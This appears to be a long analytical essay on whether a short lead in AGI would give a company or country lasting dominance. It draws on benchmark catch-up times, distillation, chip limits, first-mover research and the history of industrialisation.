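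Kokotajlo still believes that a 30-year lead could have been decisive at any time since the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid change. He points out that a company would not have to defeat a government in a war if it could gain control of that government through lobbying and other means.

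The most important exception to Kokotajlo's retraction is the case where one company does much of the research itself. He guesses that a company making 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Automated research could bring this about, because a developer whose own agents make most of its discoveries relies less on published work and can keep more of its results secret. Shared progress would then account for a smaller share of the acceleration, and the follower would have to find more of the leader's ideas for itself.

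## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading developer?

Rivals have usually caught up within months. The leading American companies often overtake one another within weeks, while Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average. But these figures come from a period when the leading developers sold access to most of their models, and the figures exclude systems that a company uses only internally.

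### How long does a model stay on top?

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, first place changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

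A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it can beat its own record before a rival does. Epoch AI keeps a list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini set the first record on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's o1 beat it in December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 on March 31, 2025. By this count, OpenAI led for six and a half months.

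Other changes in the lead are too small to mean much. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress adds about two points, which is often less than the margin of error on a single model's score. OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, but the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap.

### How far behind are the followers?

Many of the closest followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers often compare these with closed models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

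This method favors the follower. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If catching up instead requires scoring higher outright, the gap grows to six months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

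Epoch AI finds that every top-ranked model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. Predictions that China would catch up have so far been premature. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

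Estimates from the autumn of 2026 differ. In The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst puts the gap between the best Chinese and American scores on the LiveBench benchmark at a record low of 3 percent (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But a percentage gap on one benchmark doesn't show how many months behind Chinese developers are, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

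Other figures from the same period show a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the general gap could grow to nine months, but names no source for that estimate. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

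That is a gap of 18 points. Two months earlier, the browser maker Mozilla had found a gap of only three points between the best closed and open models on the same index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. Still, a few releases on either side can evidently change the gap a lot.

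All the figures in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. This equals the lead in clock time only if the follower advances from there as fast as the leader did. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a level that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead. Nobody could measure how long closing that gap would take.

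That month, Z.AI's founder told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top model in 2026, according to *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026). By late November, Z.AI's next flagship model was behind schedule.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a follower catching up. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. It didn't publish how it had trained them and hid their full reasoning from users, but rivals now knew that the approach worked and was worth spending money on. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. The scores below are from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

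| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini | 137 (o1-mini) |
| December 17, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | 143 |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | – |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | – |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 | 147 |
| May 28, 2025 | DeepSeek releases an improved R1 | 142 |

How long DeepSeek took to catch up with OpenAI depends on which models one compares. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, but it did not fully catch up on the benchmark used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* The improved R1 came out a little over five months after o1 and scored about the same. By then o3 had been available for six weeks and scored five points more.

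In January 2025, DeepSeek was further behind OpenAI than a comparison of released models would show, because OpenAI had already announced o3. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it, though the released version may have differed from the one announced.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its improved R1 with about an eighth of the computation Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached almost the same score three months earlier.

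Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite its similar benchmark scores. They think this changed only in the summer of 2026, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 became able to do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. On this view, rivals took much longer to catch up in useful work than on benchmarks.

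### How do abilities reach rivals?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, training on the answers of American models, purchased training tasks, spying and returning researchers. The distinction matters because a leader can restrict only the second part.

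A substantial part of followers' progress is homegrown. According to the newsletter *America First*, Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that have become central to American models. A follower with good researchers will make some of the leader's discoveries independently. Whatever the leader does, the follower can also learn from published papers and from open-weight models, including those of other followers.

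Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, concludes that staff moves would not matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Qian therefore thinks it is misleading to focus on people who returned to China from the United States, such as Tencent's chief AI scientist and the chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The argument is convincing about the number of researchers who move, but less so about secrets, since one person may be enough to pass on a crucial idea.

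Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It has probably become more useful as developers have shifted effort to post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained in particular skills. Post-training needs specialised examples, which a rival's model can supply in large numbers. Qian reports an estimate that post-training used about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 percent by late 2026.

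Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. Distillation and design changes may both have contributed, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each did.

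Theft of the weights would be the fastest route, and the only one that could close a three-month gap in a day.

### What do comparisons of released models leave out?

A developer can use a model for months before the public sees it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partner organisations had already been using it to find and repair flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Comparisons limited to public models during that time left out a system that was already doing important work. AISI describes Mythos Preview's improvement in hacking as one of the largest it has observed.

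OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 also came from an unreleased model, so the company was benefiting from a model that rivals could not yet buy access to or distil.

Suppose the leader uses each model internally for three months before release, and the follower releases its own immediately. If their released models are four months apart, the real gap is seven months. But followers hold models back too, and if both wait three months, the delays cancel out. The gap between releases is shorter than the real gap only if the leader waits longer than the follower, as it would if it stopped releasing its best models.

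Benchmarks may also overstate followers' abilities. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Unlike a benchmark question, a research project can go on for weeks, and an agent that gets stuck halfway may produce nothing useful. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on AISI's long attack than on the short tasks, which suggests that followers may be weaker at such work. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

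By contrast, Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up. Mozilla estimated that open models can complete tasks of a given length on METR's tests about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Neither set of tests measures whether a model can choose a promising research question, an ability that might matter most in a race to automate AI research.

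### What if the leader stopped selling access?

American companies have already made distillation harder, and this seems to have slowed some followers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the release has been delayed. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say the delay is partly due to better defences against distillation, and that new American chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. Because the delay has two reported causes, nobody can tell from it how much distillation alone had helped Z.AI.

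But a leader gains little from closing its own model if others keep selling theirs. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers became harder to collect, Moonshot began using Google's and Meta's models instead, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. If the leader withdrew its model, followers could still learn from the next-best one on sale, which might be only weeks behind.

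If every leading American company stopped selling access, distillation would mostly end, although followers could keep using the answers they had already collected. The companies could also tighten security to make spying harder, publish less, and make their staff keep secrets for longer. They could not stop Chinese researchers from making discoveries or publishing them. The leader would also find it hard to hide that AGI existed, because using its agents for anything conspicuous, such as solving famous problems or selling new products, would reveal it.

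The ChinaTalk estimate is that China would be about twice as far behind if it could not follow American work closely. This gives a rough idea of how much closing these routes might extend a lead. The gap would not double immediately, because followers would keep what they had already learned. A leader that kept its new ideas secret, as in Kokotajlo's model, would benefit mainly from discoveries made after access ended, and it might make few of these during a three-month lead unless it had millions of agents working on them.

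A leader that kept its work secret would also lose the revenue it uses to buy chips, and its researchers could no longer exchange ideas with the rest of the field. A company that expected to need another three years of investment probably could not afford secrecy.

### How much computing power would a follower need?

Followers have so far kept up despite having far fewer chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI. The two Chinese companies' models have still stayed within months of the leaders, partly because copying a known result takes fewer experiments than finding it. If the leader stopped revealing what worked, followers would have to run more experiments themselves, and their shortage of chips would matter more.

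New American rules show how quickly the shortage can become serious. Since November 19, 2026, Chinese companies have needed a licence to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The threshold is equivalent to 750 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to GSMinfo. By Epoch AI's estimate, training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them would need about a year for the same training run if they achieved 40 percent of that speed.

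Moonshot rents most of its training hardware and prefers foreign suppliers. A source cited by The Business Times says that if Moonshot lost all its overseas capacity, the time between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or more. The source also says the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models would improve by about seven points during those extra six months.

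Chinese chips could fill part of the gap, but each one is much weaker. Going by the specifications Tom's Hardware lists, NVIDIA's Rubin R200 can do about 25 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT when running models, but it has only twice as much memory and reads from it about five times as fast. Memory often limits how many agents a chip can run, so the practical difference may be well below 25-fold. China would still have to make several times as many chips to run the same number of agents.

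A follower that stole the weights wouldn't need chips to train the model, but it would still need them to run it. With a ninth of the leader's computing power, roughly Parrack's estimate for China, it could run about 330,000 agents while the leader ran three million. It would also need chips for its own experiments, or its stolen model would soon be out of date. Discussing DeepSeek, geopoliticsagi similarly argues that efficiency gains can let a follower's models match the leader's without giving it comparable data centres or getting its AI into as many businesses.

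## What does the history of firms and technologies say about being first?

Being first has usually mattered less than people expect. In the best-known study of new consumer markets, nearly half the pioneers failed. In past industrial revolutions, the countries that used a technology most widely often gained more than those that led in inventing it. But some early leads have lasted a very long time. Countries that barely industrialised in the nineteenth century are still far poorer than Britain. AI developers, unlike makers of razors or nappies, can also use their product to improve it, so the record of ordinary companies may be a poor guide to AGI.

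### Why the first company might stay ahead

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the existing research and found three sources of advantage for the first company in a market. One is technological leadership, which comes from winning a patent race or from having more practice. Suppose every doubling of a company's total output cuts its cost per unit by 20 percent. A pioneer that has made eight times as many units as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its cost per unit is about half the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The pioneer can then make money at a price where the rival can't.

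The pioneer can also buy up scarce resources, such as mineral deposits or the output of the few good suppliers. Its customers may stay because switching takes money or effort. For example, a hospital that has trained its staff on one records system is unlikely to replace it with a slightly better one.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply these ideas to AI. A developer that secures hardware, data or researchers early has an advantage if they become scarce, and it can keep its methods secret for a time.

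Followers have advantages of their own. They can build on what the pioneer paid to discover, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. They can wait to see what customers want. A new technology may make the pioneer's experience worthless, and tastes change. Since the mid-1800s, the favourite flavour of soft drink in the United States has gone from lemon to ginger ale to cola, and new companies have become market leaders. Established companies are also slow to respond, sometimes for good reason, because a better product would take sales from the one that makes them money.

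### What happened to the pioneers

By the 1980s, most of the evidence favoured pioneers. They had an average market share of 29 percent in PIMS, a large database of businesses, and almost half led their markets. But the database left out companies that had failed, and it relied on each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers". More than half said yes, including several competitors in the same market.

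In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) tried to identify the real pioneers in 50 product categories. They studied about 500 brands using 450 articles and 125 books, and preferred accounts written while each market was new. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" that ran the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, though readers today might expect the pioneer to be McDonald's.

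Golder and Tellis defined a pioneer as the first company to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name. Fourteen categories, such as soap and tea, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer, so the main results cover the other 36. Seventeen were fairly recent consumer products, 12 came from a list of brands that had mostly led their markets for 60 years, and seven had a famous pioneer. Including the last two groups should have biased the results in favor of pioneers.

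Golder and Tellis also studied early leaders, the companies with the largest market share when a category's sales began to take off.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Golder and Tellis counted failed pioneers as having zero market share and found that pioneers averaged 10 percent, compared with roughly 30 percent in earlier studies. Leaving out the failures raised their average to 19 percent, so the earlier studies' omission of failures explains about half the difference. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest arose because earlier researchers had mistaken successful followers for pioneers.

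In the categories that began after World War II, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the postwar categories. The table makes early leaders look better than it should because Golder and Tellis picked companies that had already succeeded, so it doesn't show that a company improves its chances by waiting.

A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47 percent failure rate was overstated, because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit. Golder and Tellis accept that some failed pioneers may have earned a good return. This matters a lot to an investor, but much less to the question of permanent dominance, because selling a company at a profit is not the same as dominating a market.

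Later research also cast doubt on the benefits of being first. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that being first reduced long-term profits on average. Marvin Lieberman, who co-wrote the 1988 review, now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he still thinks being first helps in some circumstances.

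Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers are more likely to thrive when their market and its technology develop slowly. In Europe, the pioneers of second-generation mobile networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, likewise found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained most from newer technology. The typical top AI model has kept its place for about seven weeks, so we should expect a pioneer in AI to struggle.

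Pioneers may do better when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, as social networks do. Even fast followers then find it hard to win users away. AI models have benefited little from this effect so far, since a company's coding agent works about as well whether or not other companies use the same one.

A company that reaches the top of an established market can stay there much longer than most pioneers do. ARF's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership* describes a study of 125 categories from 1921 to 2010. Depending on the era and type of product, it took 12 to 52 years for half the leading brands to lose their position, and those that lost it almost never regained it.

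### Fast seconds

*Colonizers and Consolidators*, by Costas Markides and Paul Geroski in strategy+business, uses the history of 20 markets to explain why pioneers fail. When a new technology appears, nobody knows what customers will want from it, so many companies rush in with different designs. More than 1,000 firms made cars in the United States at some point between 1885 and 1908. Eventually one design becomes the standard, and most companies that chose another go out of business. The winner is usually a company that then spends heavily on cheap production, a trusted brand and wide distribution. Companies are rarely good at both this and inventing.

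Chux, the first American brand of disposable nappies, cost about 9 cents a nappy, more than twice as much as having a cloth one laundered. Procter & Gamble spent five years developing Pampers and another five cutting the manufacturing cost to 3.5 cents. It then sold them nationally for 5.5 cents, and the market for disposables grew from $10 million in 1966 to $370 million in 1973, according to strategy+business' *The Innovator's Prescription* (2004). Chux's owner withdrew the brand.

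The same example also shows how hard it is to study pioneers. Markides and Geroski say Chux went on sale in 1932, while Golder and Tellis say 1950. Chux lost despite a head start of 29 years by the first date or 11 by the second.

A fast second may not last either. Apple launched the Newton, a handheld computer, in August 1993. Palm's first attempt followed three months later, and both flopped. In 1996, Palm introduced a simpler device for $299, compared with almost $1,000 for the Newton. By 2000, Palm had more than 70 percent of the market, but smartphones then made these devices obsolete.

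In a later book, *Fast second* (2005), Markides and Geroski advise large companies to let others create a market and then move in as the standard design emerges. Something like this has already happened in AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a mass-market product.

### Has OpenAI kept its lead over Anthropic?

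OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude about three and a half months later. Comparing the two companies' revenues is therefore a small test of how much a short head start helps.

The table shows annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | about $1 billion | $6 billion |
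| Around the start of 2026 | about $19 billion | over $20 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | – |
| July to August 2026 | over $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| Late September 2026 | – | about $70 billion |

These annualised figures are unaudited, and some are better sourced than others. Sherwood News attributes OpenAI's first two to its finance chief. Reuters had a single source for Anthropic's $65 billion, and Axios relied on unnamed sources for OpenAI's $70 billion. The two companies may also count sales through cloud providers differently.

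Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, so its numbers can now be compared with a firmer source. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). American rules require the annual figures in such a filing to be audited, but not the half-year figures.

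The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter. That is an annual rate of about $46 billion, which fits the figure for May. It also leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, and the table's $19 billion is four times that.

OpenAI had a head start of three and a half months and stayed ahead in revenue for about three years. Anthropic had overtaken it by August 2026. If the report of $70 billion is right, OpenAI may have regained first place by the end of September, but no Anthropic figure from the same date is available for comparison. The head start evidently helped OpenAI for much longer than it lasted, but it did not keep the company in first place.

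Part of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, but Anthropic was a follower in coding tools. GitHub introduced its coding assistant, Copilot, with an OpenAI model in 2021, more than three years before Claude Code.

The filing contains mixed evidence on switching costs. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year before, which could mean that they increasingly depend on Claude, or only that they prefer it to the alternatives for now. Anthropic also warns that customers could move to cheaper or open-source models.

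A leader's revenue helps it buy computing power, the scarcest resource in AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in six months, and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it depends on a few cloud providers and suppliers, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026), so it has not gained exclusive control of the resource, as a mining company can with a deposit.

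It is too early to judge Anthropic or OpenAI by profits, which Lieberman considers a better test than market share. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and it made an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, so outsiders cannot yet compare its profits with Anthropic's.

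### Which countries gained most from new technology?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matters more to a country's rise than dominating the newest industries. These technologies have uses throughout the economy but take decades to spread, and the country that spreads them most widely gets a long period of faster growth. The more common view is that a country rises by collecting the profits from new industries while few others can compete.

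He tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's rivals had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair iron machinery. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, including synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans in the 1980s expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more software engineers.

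According to Ding, the winners all had a large supply of ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors could start a new industry, but adapting the technology for every mill, railway and office took thousands of competent people.

Three revolutions are a small sample, and the winners had other advantages. The United States, for instance, had a huge domestic market and plenty of natural resources, so it is hard to say how much its engineers contributed. The theory is also about economic growth over decades, so it is little help in judging a technology that one country could use as a weapon before anyone else had it, as the United States could with the atomic bomb.

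The slow spread of technology is much better documented. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), traced 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. They estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

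Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which moves at its own speed. Fast progress in methods doesn't make hospitals or courts change their procedures any faster, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

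One example is the electric motor. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, a change that took about 40 years. A country that invented a better motor three months before its rivals would have had very little advantage from its lead.

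### How quickly are American businesses adopting AI?

In a Census Bureau survey that asked the same question both times, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported these figures in August 2026. At that pace, reaching 80 percent would take almost ten more years. Technologies usually spread faster midway than at the start, so it could take much less time.

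Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, though that threshold is no more than a large company might pay one employee.

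Adoption looks much faster when measured by spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and much of the growth came from existing customers. So the number of firms using AI is rising slowly, while some of them are using much more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the survey better than it fits the revenue.

Anthropic's warnings to investors suggest why many firms hesitate to use AI agents. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's warnings that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the business using it, that insurance may not cover the damage agents cause, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the agents' work. More capable agents would partly solve the reviewing problem, but the legal questions would remain until courts or legislators answered them.

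### Britain and Mali

The strongest historical evidence for lasting leads is the income gap between countries that industrialised and those that didn't. Income per person was roughly five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times as high today. The 1800 figure is a rough guess, because historians have no direct estimates for Mali before 1950 and use figures for West Africa instead, but the gap has clearly grown a lot.

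For the ratio of British to Malian incomes to rise from 5 to 25 in about 220 years, British incomes had to grow only 0.7 percentage points a year faster.

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the delay before a new technology reaches poor countries has become much shorter. The internet reached them about six years after it reached rich ones. But rich and poor countries now differ more in how intensively they use a technology once they have it. Comin and Mestieri estimate that changes in the speed and extent of adoption account for about 80 percent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

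Low wages are one reason poor countries use less machinery. A machine that costs $40,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $60,000, but not one who earns $3,000. The historian Robert Allen argues that low wages held back the spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, outside Britain. It was profitable in Britain, where labour was expensive, but much less so in France, and it would have lost money in India.

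A gap can last for centuries, as Mali's has, but Mali is a poor proxy for a close rival. Britain tried and failed to keep its lead over countries that could compete with it. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. In 1789, Samuel Slater left England having memorized the design of the best cotton-spinning machines, and within a few years he was helping to run a successful mill in Rhode Island. The United States overtook Britain in income per person around 1900. Japan started much later and caught up in the second half of the twentieth century.

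Britain's close followers had engineers, capital and governments that wanted to industrialise, whereas Mali had few of these and spent decades under French rule. China today is much more like nineteenth-century America than Mali. It has factories, researchers and good AI models, although it is short of advanced chips. If AGI produced a gap like the one between Britain and Mali, that gap would more likely be between the leading AI powers and countries that lack the computing power or money to use AI widely.

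Britain's lead was also far longer than three months, and it was already much richer than Mali before most of its industrial growth. So the comparison cannot show that a short head start caused the lasting gap.

### Would AGI follow the same pattern?

AGI could remove the obstacle Ding considers most important. Training a generation of mechanics or software engineers takes decades, but a company could start more agents in minutes. According to Franzen, Anthropic wants to turn Claude into millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. Such agents could adapt software for each business, redesign its procedures and teach its staff.

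This would help the leading country most if it kept the agents for itself. If it sold access abroad, foreign businesses would get the same AI engineers on the same day, and another country might adopt AI faster than the one that built it.

A shortage of skilled people is only one cause of delay, so Amdahl's law applies here too. If a technology would normally take 30 years to spread and agents removed 90 percent of the delay, it would still take three years, twelve times as long as a three-month lead. In that time, a follower could sign up customers, install machines and perhaps overtake the leader.

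But an AI developer can give its agents to its own researchers without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, and it needs no sales team, contract or regulator's approval to do so. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is a rise of more than 75 percentage points in about 15 months, while adoption among American firms rose by four points in eight months. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that using AI to speed up its research may make its models advance faster than its safety measures.

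This weakens the analogy with Ding's cases and with *AI as Normal Technology*, but only for goals that the developer can reach by itself, the clearest being better AI. Making a country richer still requires businesses across the economy to change how they work.

The business record could mislead for a similar reason. Pioneers often lost because a follower arrived with newer technology, as Procter & Gamble did with Pampers after ten years of work. A developer with millions of AI researchers could look for the next technology itself and replace its own product before a rival did. Gillette kept its lead this way, repeatedly releasing new razors that took sales from its old ones. But a follower that reached AGI three months later could put its own agents to work on the same search.

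None of the markets that Golder and Tellis studied had a finish line, and Askell and colleagues point out that the AI race may not have one either. If it doesn't, the leader has to win again with each new generation of AI, and the history of pioneers gives a follower good reason to expect another chance. That history would give much less reason if the first AGI could stop anyone else from building a second, because Chux had no way to stop Procter & Gamble from making diapers.

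## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

It could, but probably not because of a three-month lead alone. Growth would have to keep speeding up, the leader and its allies would need more than half of world output, and they would have to stop other countries from copying their technology. Most economists doubt that growth would speed up so much, and preventing the copying would take an enormous effort.

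In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes the case that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until the other economies hardly matter. He calls his conclusions tentative. Davidson also worked on the estimates of how far automated AI research could accelerate.

### Why a bigger economy might pull away

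In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. The American economy is about eight times as big as the British one, and it would still be eight times as big in a century.

Under superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic formula, like the one for AI capability:

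**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 1, and two blocs that share neither trade nor technology start with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Time | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
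| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output just before t = 1.67, so it must fail before then. The timing in years depends on how fast the blocs are growing at the start. If the larger one starts out growing 3 percent a year, it reaches 86 percent of the total after 30 years and 98 percent after 33. If it starts at 30 percent, it reaches those shares after 3 and 3.3 years.

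Both blocs follow the same growth curve, with the larger one further along it. Davidson calculates that an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

The 14-year figure comes from the size of the economy, not from who built AGI first. At the same growth rate, a three-month lead would make a country's economy about 9 percent larger. A short lead in AI therefore helps mainly if the leader can use it to gain a much bigger share of world output.

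Davidson expects growth to speed up because AI would let an economy produce its own workers. A company today can spend its profits on machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. With AGI and capable robots, more output would pay for more workers, which would produce more output. If some of these workers also improved the technology, each doubling of output could come sooner than the last.

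Something similar may have happened before. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world economic growth accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, when rising output also meant a rising population. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years.

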